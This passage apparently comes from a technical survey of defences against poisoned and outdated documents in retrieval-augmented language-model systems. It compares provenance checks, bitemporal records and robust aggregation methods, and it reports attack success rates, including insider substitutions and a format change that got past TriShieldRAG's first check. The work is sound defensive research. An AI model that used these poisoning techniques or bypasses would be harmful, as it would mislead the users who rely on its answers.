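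| Refund policy | Refunds | Signature | A manager who didn't write it |
| Supplier's catalogue | That supplier's products | Supplier's account | Purchasing staff |
| Customer emails | Nothing | Mail system | Nobody; used only as customers' reports |

The second column is needed because a catalogue from the right supplier can still contain a false sentence about company X's refunds. Each entry should also cover a specific part of a website, not the whole site.

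When a document arrives, the system goes through six steps:

1. **Identify the source.** The software matches the account or web address that delivered the document to an entry in the register. It ignores any publisher named in the text.
2. **Check the subject.** The software compares the document's claims with the subjects on which the source has authority. It leaves out the catalogue's sentence about refunds or marks it as unconfirmed.
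3. **Verify the origin.** The software checks the signature. If there is none, it fetches the page itself from the registered address and doesn't accept a forwarded copy.
4. **Store a hash.** A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing even one character almost certainly produces a different hash.
5. **Record the approval.** The record names the person or automatic rule that accepted the document, and the time.
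6. **Index the passages.** Each passage carries the document's identifier, so the system can find its record when it retrieves the passage.

Indexing comes last because a passage can affect answers as soon as the retriever can find it. Approval delays genuine updates, so the system may automatically approve documents from low-risk sources.

The hash protects documents after approval. In *RAGShield*, Patil (2026) developed two versions of a defence for government question-answering systems. The first compared new documents with the existing collection but didn't recheck those already in it. When a simulated insider replaced 20 existing documents with copies that differed by a single number, the attack succeeded on 17.5% of questions. Patil recommends storing hashes when the system goes into service, regularly comparing documents with official sources, and requiring new approval for every change.

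A hash can't reveal a change if the person who alters the document can also replace the hash, so the operator should keep the two under separate control. One option is an append-only log, in which nobody can change earlier entries unnoticed. *Civilizational Metamaterials* (2026) describes an internet standard called SCITT that works this way. An institution submits a signed statement, and a separate service adds it to the log and issues a receipt. If an operator logged approvals like this, an employee who approved a false document couldn't later deny having approved it.

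### What a signature proves

A publisher signs a document with a private key, a secret number that only the publisher should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text. If company X signs an announcement that names Jones as chief executive, a valid signature shows that nobody without the key forged it and that the wording hasn't changed since it was signed.

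A signature doesn't prove that Jones has the job, or that the company still controls its key. *Witnessd* (2026) points out that it doesn't show who wrote the text either, since a person can sign something that a language model produced. The signing date is also only the signer's claim unless an independent service has added a timestamp.

The first version of RAGShield included signature checks, and Patil measured what they achieved alone. The test used 200 questions and a small corpus of 500 passages:

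| Simulated attacker | Success with no defence | Success with signature checks only |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 13% | 0% |
| Forger | 8% | 0% |
| Insider with valid credentials | 8% | 8% |
| Insider who also plants supporting documents | 11% | 11% |

The attacks were weak even without a defence, but the pattern doesn't depend on their strength. An insider's document has a valid signature, so a signature check alone will accept it. Requiring a second person's approval helps, because an attacker then needs two accomplices or two stolen accounts.

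*Civilizational Metamaterials* argues that perfect signatures from a corrupt institution are more dangerous than poor signatures from an honest one, because they give false assurance. Labels in a prompt could also give false assurance. Language models already tend to favour claims attributed to government agencies, and labelling a false passage "verified" might make it even more persuasive. The label "signed by company X" is more accurate because it states only what the signature shows.

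Most operators can't rely on signatures yet. Patil notes that the US Government Publishing Office signs documents in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, but most government documents have no such system. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared four large vendors, including Amazon, OpenAI and Google, and found that none offers cryptographic provenance for retrieval collections. Their products return source addresses with retrieved text, but the citations in an answer are the model's own attributions and include nothing that would reveal tampering.

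Fetching a page from its registered address over an encrypted connection is a reasonable substitute for a signature. The operator can confirm that the site's server sent the text at that time. Outsiders can't check this later as they could with a signature, so they have to rely on the operator's log as evidence.

### Checking figures against other documents

To catch insiders, the second version of RAGShield checks what a document says, though only its numbers. These are a hard case for filters that compare vectors. Many encoders make a passage's vector by averaging the vectors of its n tokens. If changing a number affects t tokens, and none of their vectors moves by more than B, the average moves by at most

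(t/n) × B

This limit applies no matter how much money is at stake. When Patil changed a tax deduction from $22,500 to $72,500, the similarity between the old and new passages was 0.9998. The proof assumes that the vectors of the surrounding words stay the same, which isn't true of modern encoders, so the measurements are better evidence than the formula. Of 174 altered passages, the strictest threshold flagged one with one encoder and three with another.

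RAGShield therefore extracts the numbers and compares them directly. Its software finds amounts and percentages, and links each one to the thing it describes, such as "standard deduction, single filer, 15,000, dollars". It then looks up the same item in a register built from the other documents:

- If at least two other entries cover the item and more than 80% agree, it accepts the figure.
- If none agrees, or if the only other entry gives a different figure, it marks the new one as suspicious.
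- If some agree and others don't, it marks the figure as disputed.

The system replaces any retrieved passage that contains a suspicious or disputed figure with a trusted passage containing the figure most sources agree on. A calendar also lists when each kind of figure normally changes. For example, the IRS, the US tax agency, publishes many new amounts in October and November, so a change in May alerts a human reviewer.

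Patil tested this on 2,742 passages from five IRS publications, with 430 altered figures. A filter based on vectors let 82% of the altered figures through, while RAGShield stopped all 430. When the attacker knew RAGShield's design, 43 of 139 altered figures got past it, always because the software failed to recognise a number written in an unusual form. The register also has to be mostly correct. RAGShield caught 83% of altered figures when all three of the register's sources were clean, but 46% when all three were poisoned.

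It is much less clear how often this would block a genuine change. Patil reports no false alarms on 100 ordinary passages, but these were encyclopaedia text with no government figures, so the comparison never ran. The calendar passed all its tests, but there were only eight.

One of Patil's examples shows the risk. The tests treat a $15,000 deduction for single filers as correct. The IRS announced that amount for 2025, but a law signed on July 4, 2025 raised it to $15,750. The first document with the new amount would have conflicted with every other source and arrived outside the usual months, so both checks would have counted against it. If the software then substituted the agreed figure, taxpayers would get an outdated answer until somebody updated the register. For a figure that a legislature can change at any time, it would be safer to hold the new document and tell users that a change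 is under review.

### Valid time and recorded time

Valid time is the period in which a claim holds in the world, and recorded time is the period in which the system's records contain it. The two often differ. Suppose company X gave customers 30 days to return goods from January 1, 2025, and cut this to 14 days on March 1, 2026. The assistant's software didn't read the new policy until March 20. A system that keeps both times would then hold three records:

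| Record | Refund window | Valid from | Valid until | Recorded from | Recorded until | Replaced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 days | Jan 1, 2025 | No known end | Jan 2, 2025 | Mar 20, 2026 | B, which adds the end date |
| B | 30 days | Jan 1, 2025 | Mar 1, 2026 | Mar 20, 2026 | Still current | C, because the policy changed |
| C | 14 days | Mar 1, 2026 | No known end | Mar 20, 2026 | Still current | – |

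The policy has only two versions, but the first has two records. Simply adding an end date to record A would take less space, but it would no longer show that, until March 20, the system listed the 30-day policy as still in force.

Each query gives two dates, t for the time it asks about and s for the state of the records. The system returns the record for which

valid from ≤ t < valid until  and  recorded from ≤ s < recorded until

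| Question | t | s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the refund window now? | Today | Today | 14 days (C) |
| What was it on March 10, 2026? | March 10 | Today | 14 days (C) |
| What would the assistant have said on March 10, 2026? | March 10 | March 10 | 30 days (A) |

A customer who asked on March 10 could therefore have received an answer that was already nine days out of date. If the database stored only valid time, the company would see that the right answer was 14 days and might conclude that the customer had misremembered. *TGMS* (2026) describes a database of this kind and adds that a query about an earlier state must also hide later changes to the record. A query for March 10 should show record A with no end to its recorded time, because nobody had closed it yet.

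The date of the question may still be the wrong value for t. If the new policy covers only orders placed on or after March 1, a customer who ordered on February 20 keeps the 30-day window even when asking in late March. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) handles a similar problem in legislation by storing the period when a text is formally valid separately from the period it applies to. A refund system could similarly store the range of order dates each policy covers.

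*TGMS* also separates a change in the world from a mistake in the records. When company X shortens its refund window, the system ends the old policy's valid time. If an employee had typed 41 days instead of 14, the system would end the recorded time of that entry and add a corrected one. A poisoned document needs to be handled as a mistake in the records. Suppose a false 90-day policy entered the records on June 1 and the operator found it on June 8. If the operator ended only its valid time, the system would keep giving customers the false answer that a 90-day window had applied during that week.

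The dates have to be in the model's prompt as well as in the database. Rajah (2026), in *post-graph-rag*, used 500 questions about long chat histories to test a system that stores both times. Including each fact's valid period in the prompt raised the score on questions about time from 50% to 88%. That fits the earlier finding that large models handle outdated advice well when given its end date.

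Rajah's system also needs a rule for when one record replaces another. The operator lists relations that can't hold together, and a record from a later document then closes a conflicting record from an earlier one. This doesn't require dates in the text, which is useful because most prose doesn't give them. As with Yadav's rule, a false update can close a true record, but the source register can limit this. If only company X's policy page has authority over refunds, a forum post about a new 14-day limit remains a report and can't close record A.

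A system should keep the old wording of a fact after replacing it. An early version of Yadav's software saved space by merging nearly identical facts. Its accuracy on unchanged facts fell to 0.62 in one test and 0.13 in another, below that of ordinary retrieval, because merging had discarded details that later questions needed.

### Dates as claims and as observations

In *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026), whoever adds a fact supplies its valid time, but the database sets the recorded time from its own clock. An operator should also record these two times separately for documents, because an author can write a false date in the text, but an outsider can't change the record of when the system first received it without breaking into the system.

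| Date | What it can be used for | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Publication date in the text | Ordering documents from trusted sources | That the text is really that old |
| Start date in the text | Setting valid time, if the source has authority on the subject | That an unauthorised source is right |
| Time first seen | Finding backdated text and reconstructing past answers | When the claim became true |

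Regular crawls narrow down when a page changed. If the crawler found the 30-day policy on March 13 and the 14-day policy on March 20, company X changed the page between those dates. The new page gives March 1 as the effective date. The system should use March 1 as the start of valid time, because the company decides its own refund policy. The crawl records could still matter in a dispute, because they show that customers couldn't have read the new policy there before March 13.

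The same comparison can expose a backdated page, but only if the crawler has visited the site before. On a first visit, even ten-year-old pages are new to the crawler. A start date earlier than the last visit that found the old text deserves a reviewer's attention, because accepting it changes the system's answers about the past. Future start dates are easier to handle. If a policy announced in February takes effect on March 1, the system can store it in February, and the query rule will leave it out of answers about the present until March 1.

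### Withdrawing a document

Deleting a file doesn't necessarily remove it from a system's answers. RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *ConfusedPilot*, tested this on Copilot for Microsoft 365, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's documents. They deleted a document, or only the relevant text in it, and repeated the same question until the answer changed. On average, the deleted information went on appearing for this long:

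| What they deleted | Planted false information | Genuine information |
|---|---|---|
| The whole document | 42 seconds | 164 seconds |
| Only the relevant text | 74 seconds | 183 seconds |

In 2024, Copilot answered from an index and cache that it updated periodically, without checking whether the source still existed. In one example, the answer repeated figures from a deleted sales report and cited it with a dead link, so the reader couldn't find out who had written the report. This behavior may have changed since. By September 2026, according to *Beyond Training*, returning source addresses with retrieved text was standard in the large vendors' retrieval services. The addresses make a missing source easier to detect, but they don't remove the stored copy.

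A delay of a few minutes is short compared with the wait of up to a week when the operator rebuilds the index every Sunday. The operator can block a document immediately by adding it to a list of withdrawn documents that the software checks before any passage reaches the model. The operator can then delete the document's vectors and clear any stored search results and answers that used it.

Text derived from a poisoned document is harder to remove than the document itself. RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe an employee who saves one of Copilot's false answers in a new report. Copilot then indexes the report, so deleting the original document doesn't remove the false information. To find such copies, the system has to record which documents were used to produce each summary, extracted fact and saved answer.

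Rajah's system stores the passages that contributed to each extracted fact. If two documents support a fact and the operator withdraws one, the fact can stay, with the other as its source. A summary's sentences may combine several documents, so when one is withdrawn, the software has to rewrite the summary from those that remain.

How much of a withdrawn document to keep depends on why it was withdrawn. Company X's old refund policy should remain available for questions about the past. A poisoned document should not be used in any answer, but investigators will need a copy that the retriever can't reach. If the law requires the company to erase somebody's personal data, the company has to delete it from the history too. The database in *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store* never physically removes old versions, so an operator using such a design would need a separate way to erase data.

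### Official guidance and law

Most official guidance on these measures is voluntary. The 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards institute, classifies attacks and possible mitigations but sets no obligations. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, includes weaknesses in vectors and embeddings in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for language-model applications. Its voluntary recommendations include accepting data only from trusted, verified sources and auditing the collection regularly.

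NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is joint guidance from US agencies and their international partners. It covers data used to operate AI systems as well as to train them, so it extends to a retrieval corpus. ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* lists the guidance's three areas of risk as the data supply chain, poisoned data and data drift, or gradual change in the data a system receives. The first of the guidance's ten steps is to verify that sources use trusted, reliable and accurate data, and the second is to maintain the data's integrity. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, only "encouraged" organisations to review the guidance.

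Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will be binding only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of high-risk uses. Company X's refund assistant would probably not count as high-risk, but a system that retrieves documents to assess job applicants could. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, they now apply from December 2, 2027 for systems classed as high-risk by their use, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

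The article's wording does not fully fit retrieval. The text reproduced by activeMind.legal defines data poisoning as an attempt to manipulate "the training data set", which does not normally include a retrieval corpus. A broader sentence requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter a system's outputs by exploiting its vulnerabilities. That probably covers an outsider who plants a document, but it less clearly covers an employee with permission to edit the corpus. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 15* also calls for resilience to errors and inconsistencies, which could include outdated documents.

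Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it doesn't prescribe signatures, hashes or source registers. Providers must also declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. Technical standards are supposed to give providers a recognised way to show that they comply. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

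## Combining passages when some may be false

Checking a document's source won't stop every poisoned document. An employee with permission to edit a page can add a false sentence to it, and a web search can return pages the operator has never approved. Because some false passages can still reach the model, another defence is to limit how much any one of them can change the answer.

Most of these methods rely on agreement among the retrieved passages. If most of the passages are true, they should agree with each other, and a false one will stand out. But a true passage can also stand out when the others are outdated. If the board of company X has replaced Smith with Jones, and only one of ten passages reports the change, that passage looks just like a poisoned one.

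### Answering from each passage separately

When a model reads ten passages in one prompt, a single persuasive passage can change how it treats the other nine. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which prevents this by asking the model the question ten times, with only one passage each time. A poisoned passage can then corrupt only one of the ten answers.

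The software then has to combine the answers. A simple vote works for multiple-choice questions, but in free text "Everest" and "Mount Everest" would count as different answers. RobustRAG counts keywords instead:

1. The model answers from each passage alone, or says "I don't know" if the passage contains nothing relevant.
2. The software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one.
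3. It discards every keyword whose count is below a threshold μ.
4. The model receives the question and the remaining keywords, in alphabetical order, and writes the final answer.

The threshold is

μ = min(α × n, β)

where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.3 and β to 3. If all ten passages produce an answer, a keyword must appear in at least three answers to survive.

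In the example, "Smith" appears in at least nine answers and "Jones" in one. The software discards "Jones", so the final answer is "Smith". It also discards the tenth passage's recent date if only one answer includes it, so the date doesn't help. Once three passages name Jones, both names reach the final prompt, but the model may have to choose between them without dates or sources.

The threshold μ is lower when few passages answer the question. If only three do, μ is 0.9, so a keyword that appears in just one passage is kept. A single report about a little-known company therefore has a better chance of affecting the answer, whether the report is true or false.

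### How many poisoned passages an answer can withstand

RobustRAG can come with a certificate, a proof that up to a stated number of poisoned passages can't change the answer to a given question. The majority vote is the simplest case. Suppose Smith still runs company X and all ten retrieved passages say so. An attacker then inserts b passages that name Jones, which push the b lowest-ranked genuine passages out of the list. Smith now has 10 − b votes and Jones has b. Smith wins if

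10 − b > b

so the answer withstands up to four poisoned passages, whatever they say and wherever they rank.

If the genuine passages don't all agree, the software leaves out the b lowest-ranked ones and counts the votes from the rest. The winning answer is safe if it leads by more than b votes, because each inserted passage can add only one vote to another answer.

Keyword counting gives a different limit. With a threshold of three, two poisoned passages can't get a new keyword into the final prompt, but three would let the attacker add any word, so no proof of robustness is possible.

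Keywords just below the threshold need a further check. Suppose the attacker inserts one passage, and among the nine genuine answers that remain, eight mention Smith and two mention Brown, a former chief executive. The attacker can't remove "Smith" but can decide whether "Brown" reaches the threshold of three. The final prompt therefore contains either "Smith" alone or both names. The software runs the model on both versions and certifies the question only if both answers are correct.

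Xiang and colleagues tested the keyword method on 100 questions from Natural Questions and 100 from RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current news. They used ten passages from Google Search for each question and allowed for one poisoned passage. The last column shows how often a PoisonedRAG passage succeeded without and with the defence:

| Questions and model | Correct, plain retrieval | Correct, RobustRAG | Certified | Attack success |
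|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, Mistral 7B | 61% | 54% | 47% | 37% → 6% |
| Natural Questions, Llama 2 7B | 57% | 58% | 51% | 38% → 4% |
| Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 | 59% | 54% | 37% | 14% → 5% |
| RealtimeQA, Mistral 7B | 69% | 59% | 45% | 80% → 7% |
| RealtimeQA, Llama 2 7B | 61% | 57% | 49% | 76% → 5% |
| RealtimeQA, GPT-3.5 | 65% | 56% | 38% | 32% → 5% |

Certified accuracy of 47% means that for 47 of the 100 questions, no single inserted passage could have produced a wrong answer. The method also lowered ordinary accuracy by 4 to 10 points on the news questions and by up to 7 points on Natural Questions.

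These certificates depend on several assumptions. The limit applies to the retrieved passages, so one planted file split into several passages can exceed it. The basic proof covers an attacker who inserts passages but doesn't alter genuine ones. The model must also always give the same answer to the same prompt. GPT-3.5 didn't guarantee this, so its figures are averages over five runs.

The most important restriction is that computing a certificate requires the correct answer and a clean set of passages. So an operator can use certificates to compare systems on test questions, but can't obtain one for a question a user has just asked.

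### Keeping the largest consistent group

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also first has the model answer from each passage alone, but uses those answers only to select passages. The model then reads the selected passages in full, including any dates and sources that keyword counting would have removed.

A second, smaller model estimates the probability that each pair of answers is contradictory. Ten answers make 45 pairs. The software treats two answers as contradictory if that probability is at least 0.5, then looks for the largest group of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. With ten passages there are only 1,024 possible groups, so it can check them all in milliseconds.

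If two groups are equally large, the software chooses the one with the higher-ranked passages. In an example with five passages, the groups {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5} are both consistent, and it keeps the first.

For company X, the answer "Jones" contradicts all nine "Smith" answers, so the largest consistent group is the nine outdated passages. The software discards the genuine update even if it comes from the company's own website and ranks first, because rank only breaks ties. If five passages named each person, the software would keep the group containing the top-ranked passage.

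Shen and colleagues favour high-ranking passages because search engines have spent more than two decades making it hard for manipulators to reach the top results. That argument is weaker for a company corpus whose retriever ranks passages only by similarity to the question, since an attacker can write text that resembles the question. For long lists, they draw small samples, selecting more reliable passages more often. An operator could give the company's leadership page a high weight, but the other passages in a sample could still outnumber it.

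If the contradiction detector never made a mistake, the method would keep every genuine passage and no poisoned ones whenever fewer than half were poisoned. Shen and colleagues also prove that, with an imperfect detector, the chance of keeping a poisoned passage shrinks exponentially as the number of retrieved passages grows, provided that at most a fifth of the passages are poisoned and the detector's error rates are low enough.

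The permitted error rates are low. For ten passages, two of them poisoned, the formulas allow the detector to wrongly report a contradiction in at most about 6% of pairs of genuine answers. At that limit, it may miss at most about 14% of the contradictions between genuine and poisoned answers. The theorem also holds only when the number of passages is "large enough", which may exclude a list of ten. The detector that Shen and colleagues chose was right 91% of the time on an ordinary test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those scores don't measure the same errors, but they suggest that a skilled attacker might push the detector's error rates above the limits.

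The proof also treats any contradiction between two genuine passages as a detector error, but genuine passages do contradict each other when, for example, a chief executive has just changed.

Shen and colleagues presented the method at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. They report that it resisted attacks better than earlier defences, stayed accurate when there was no attack, and did well on long answers, which had been difficult for RobustRAG.

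### Comparing vectors instead of answers

Generating a separate answer from each passage takes one model call per passage. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids these calls by looking for agreement among the passages' vectors. It forms every possible group of n passages and gives each group a vector. It then finds the smallest region that is centred on one group's vector and contains more than half of the group vectors. The passages in that central group, weighted by their similarity to the question, serve as evidence for the answer.

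For this to work, more than half of the groups must contain no poisoned passage. Ten passages make 45 pairs, of which 28 are clean if two passages are poisoned, which is enough, but only 21 are clean if three are. With groups of three, even two poisoned passages are too many, because only 56 of the 120 groups are clean.

On MS MARCO, with 20% of the retrieved passages poisoned, Tan and colleagues report 71% accuracy and a 1% attack success rate. They prove a limit on how far poisoned passages can move the combined vector. This limit doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because changing one name in a passage can change the answer while barely moving the passage's vector. In the example, 36 of the 45 pairs contain only passages that name Smith, so the genuine update probably has little effect.

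In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) measure how each passage changes the internal state of a separate model that reads it with the question. Their software removes what these changes have in common, discards the outliers and keeps at most half of the passages, rounded up. They argue that a false claim leaves a trace that an attacker can't remove by rewording the text. But the filter measures distance from the majority, so it could also discard a true claim that most passages contradict. The proof assumes that fewer than half of the passages are poisoned and that their traces are clearly separate from those of genuine passages.

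### Using model memory as another source

AstuteRAG, which the PURPOSE attack targeted, also has the model write a text about the question from its own memory. The system then sorts this text and the retrieved passages into consistent and conflicting groups, and answers from the group it rates most reliable.

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) puts a filter before a similar step. Attackers often generate several versions of the same false passage, and these have similar vectors. TrustRAG sorts the retrieved passages into two clusters and removes one if its passages are suspiciously alike. It also checks how many words they share, so that it doesn't discard a group of genuine passages because of a single poisoned one. The model then compares the remaining passages with its memory and chooses which to rely on.

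Zhou and colleagues tested these methods with Mistral Nemo 12B and one PoisonedRAG passage per question. "Correct" refers to accuracy without an attack:

| Method | Natural Questions: correct | Natural Questions: attack success | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 70% | – | 57% | – |
| Plain retrieval | 69% | 51% | 78% | 68% |
| RobustRAG | 57% | 9% | 54% | 27% |
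| AstuteRAG | 72% | 10% | 76% | 24% |
| TrustRAG, clustering only | 66% | 40% | 74% | 54% |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 69% | 11% | 78% | 13% |

Almost three quarters of TrustRAG's protection here came from comparing passages with the model's memory. The rest came from clustering, which is meant for groups of planted passages rather than a single one. The model answered Natural Questions as well from memory as with retrieval, so this dataset is an unusually easy test for a defence that relies on memory.

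The results also depend on the attack. *Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) used an attack trained to survive reranking and rewording. Averaged over five question sets, it succeeded on 27.5% of questions with plain retrieval, 26.0% with TrustRAG and 14.3% with RobustRAG.

On the question about company X, both AstuteRAG and TrustRAG would probably answer "Smith", because the model's memory matches the nine outdated passages. A few days later, when many more passages name Jones, TrustRAG's clustering might remove them. Newspapers often reprint a company's announcement almost word for word, and several copies of the same genuine report would look much like a set of planted passages. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this case.

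### Agreement doesn't prove truth

Successive defences can fail together if they all rely on the same passages. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, July 2026) combines three defences. It checks each document when it arrives, reranks the retrieved passages by a trust score, and has three models from different companies vote on the answer. With five poisoned passages per question, it cut the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions from 79% to 1%.

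Almost all of that improvement came from the first check, but all 500 poisoned documents passed that check after a simple change to their format. The attack then succeeded on 62% of questions with the defence and 56% without it.

To see why the other two layers failed, Mohanty and colleagues bypassed the first check and varied the number of poisoned passages among the five retrieved. They asked 100 questions at each level:

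| Poisoned passages | Attack success | Agreement between the models | Questions where a retry discarded a genuine passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 | 11 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 | 6 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 | 0 |

Agreement among the three models was highest, at 0.96, when all five passages were poisoned and the attack succeeded 99% of the time. It was almost as high when none were poisoned, so an operator couldn't tell from a score of 0.95 whether all the passages were poisoned or none were. The models were trained differently, but they were given the same passages and made the same mistakes.

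The last column shows another drawback. When the models disagreed, the system discarded the least trusted passage and tried again. Without an attack, it discarded a genuine passage on 11 of the 100 questions, because the models had worded the same fact differently. The system might well discard a lone report about Jones, since the trust score depends partly on how consistent a passage is with the others.

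Mohanty and colleagues consider RobustRAG's approach sounder because each answer comes from a different passage. But putting each passage in a separate prompt doesn't make the sources independent. For example, nine articles from Smith's time in office can all be outdated for the same reason.

A certificate can even protect an outdated answer. Suppose the retriever returns the nine outdated passages and ranks the genuine report about Jones first. If b more passages naming Jones enter the list and push out b that name Smith, the vote is 9 − b for Smith to 1 + b for Jones. Smith still wins when b is 3, so no three new passages can change the answer, even if all three are genuine reports that Jones has the job.

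### Four systems facing the same false update

The design of a system can matter as much as any added filter. In the May 2026 comparison that measured CorruptRAG against plain retrieval and a search agent, Korn also tested two other designs. One was MADAM-RAG, the debate method that PURPOSE also attacked. The other was a recursive language model, which writes code to search and compare a large body of text and calls itself on selected parts. All four used the same model, and the attacker planted one false update per question:

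| System | Correct, no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Search agent | 92.4% | 43.8% |
| MADAM-RAG | 56.6% | 45.5% |
| Recursive language model | 91.5% | 24.4% |

The attack rates cover only questions that each system answered correctly without an attack. They differ by nearly 58 points, although three of the systems were about equally accurate.

The recursive model's result is hard to interpret because it typically had about 2,600 passages, while plain retrieval had ten. Its lower rate may come from better comparison of the evidence, from the large number of genuine passages, or from both. If the number of genuine passages explains it, the model would also overlook a single genuine update. The recursive model's median time per answer was 79.5 seconds, compared with 11.0 for the agent and 6.4 for plain retrieval.

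MADAM-RAG gave no definite answer to 41% of the questions even without an attack. Korn's version differed from the original and performed much worse, so this result may understate how well the method works. Debate did remove one of CorruptRAG's advantages, because once the system had retrieved the planted passage, calling the other sources outdated worked no better than simply contradicting them. But simple contradiction still succeeded about half of the time.

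Korn chose questions for which the retriever could find a correct passage, and every planted update was false, so the comparison can't show which design would accept the news about Jones.

### Withholding an answer

Telling a model to look for contradictions helps only a little. In one test by Yu and colleagues, this instruction reduced the attack success rate from 34% to 24%. The model's reasoning sometimes mentioned a contradiction, but the model still gave the false answer.

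The Cordon-MAS system prevents the model that writes the answer from reading the retrieved text. An extractor turns the passages into short claims, such as "company X – chief executive – Jones". An auditor compares claims from different documents. A gate then checks whether the approved claims are sufficient, and a final component writes the answer from those claims alone.

The auditor gives each claim a risk score:

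R = I × (1 − S)

I measures how much the answer changes when the software removes the claim, and S is the share of comparable claims from other documents that support it. The auditor rejects a claim if R is above 0.65.

For the claim about Jones, S is 0 because no other passage supports it. If removing the claim would change the answer a lot, with I at 0.8, R is also 0.8 and the auditor rejects it. Each claim about Smith has support from eight of the other nine documents, so its risk can't exceed about 0.11. If the nine outdated claims leave the Jones claim with little influence, it may pass the audit, but the gate could then find a conflict and withhold the answer. The formula penalises any unsupported claim that would change the answer, including an important first report.

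Cordon-MAS reduced the average attack success rate from 27.5% to 2.1% in the main test, which used about 50 questions from each of five sets. The 2.1% figure is probably too low, because on scientific claims the rate was 2% in the first sample of 50 questions but 26.5% in a new sample of 100, even with a stronger auditor. Without any defence, the rate in the larger sample was 65.3%. When several planted documents supported one another, 63% of attempts got past every check.

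Some of the protection also comes from refusing to answer. In a CorruptRAG test on 50 Natural Questions, the attack succeeded on five questions without the defence and on none with it, but the gate blocked 25 of the 50. Even without an attack, Cordon-MAS answered only half of the questions from that set. Combining its answer rates with its accuracy on the questions it did answer gives these results without an attack:

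| Questions | System | Correct | Wrong or partly correct | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Plain retrieval | 66% | 34% | 0% |
| Natural Questions | Cordon-MAS | 39% | 11% | 50% |
| MS MARCO | Plain retrieval | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| MS MARCO | Cordon-MAS | 64% | 15% | 21% |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | Plain retrieval | 46% | 54% | 0% |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | Cordon-MAS | 64% | 10% | 26% |

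On SciFact, Cordon-MAS is better on both counts, with more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. On Natural Questions, the choice depends on the stakes. If a is the harm from a wrong answer and u the harm from no answer, Cordon-MAS is better when

0.34 × a > 0.11 × a + 0.50 × u

or when a wrong answer does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as no answer. A system that approves payments would probably meet that condition, but a general help desk might not. A higher risk of attack would favour Cordon-MAS further.

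A refusal is more useful if it explains the conflict. For company X, the system could report that older sources name Smith but one recent source names Jones, with links to both. The user would then learn of a possible change without being told an unconfirmed claim as fact.

The extra model calls also limit where these methods are practical. Plain retrieval needs one call per question. Cordon-MAS needs three or four and costs 2.8 times as much, while TriShieldRAG needs three to six. RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG each need 11 for ten passages, although ten of those can run in parallel. PRA-RAG adds none, but it must compare the vectors of many groups.

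An operator could save money by using the slower methods only when the retrieved passages disagree. This would work when one passage contradicts the other nine, but not when every passage is poisoned or the retriever has missed the only report of a change. For high-stakes questions, the system therefore needs to check an outside source even when all ten passages agree.

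## Deciding whether a fact has changed

Voting methods compare the passages retrieved at one moment. A system that has kept its earlier answer to the same question can also test whether the new passages are strong enough to replace that answer. *RADAR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), presented at ICML, builds a defence around this comparison. The defence is meant to resist attacks while still accepting real changes, which few others attempt.

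### Separating reliable passages from unreliable ones

Like RobustRAG, RADAR first has the model answer from each passage alone. For each pair of answers, a second model estimates, from 0 to 1, how strongly they support each other (M) and contradict each other (C). RADAR then uses the M scores to calculate each passage's centrality, which is high if the passage agrees with many others that are themselves central.

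The software then assigns three kinds of cost:

- Discarding passage i costs Sᵢ, its centrality multiplied by e^(−i/k), where i is its rank and k is the number of passages.
- Keeping it costs Fᵢ, its average contradiction with the other passages, weighted by their centrality.
- Keeping one passage and discarding another costs M for that pair, so passages that support each other tend to stay together.

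These weights define a graph in which each passage is a point with lines to every other passage, to a source (keep) and to a sink (discard). Choosing which passages to keep means cutting lines until nothing connects the source to the sink. The minimum cut is the one whose lines have the lowest total weight, and a standard algorithm finds it exactly, in about 3 milliseconds for 50 passages.

Take three passages, with A and B naming Smith and C naming Jones. Let S be 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 for A, B and C, and let F be 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. M is 0.9 between A and B, and 0.05 between C and each of the others. Four of the eight possible choices cost:

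| Passages kept | Cost of discarding | Cost of keeping | Cost of separating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| All three | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Only C | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

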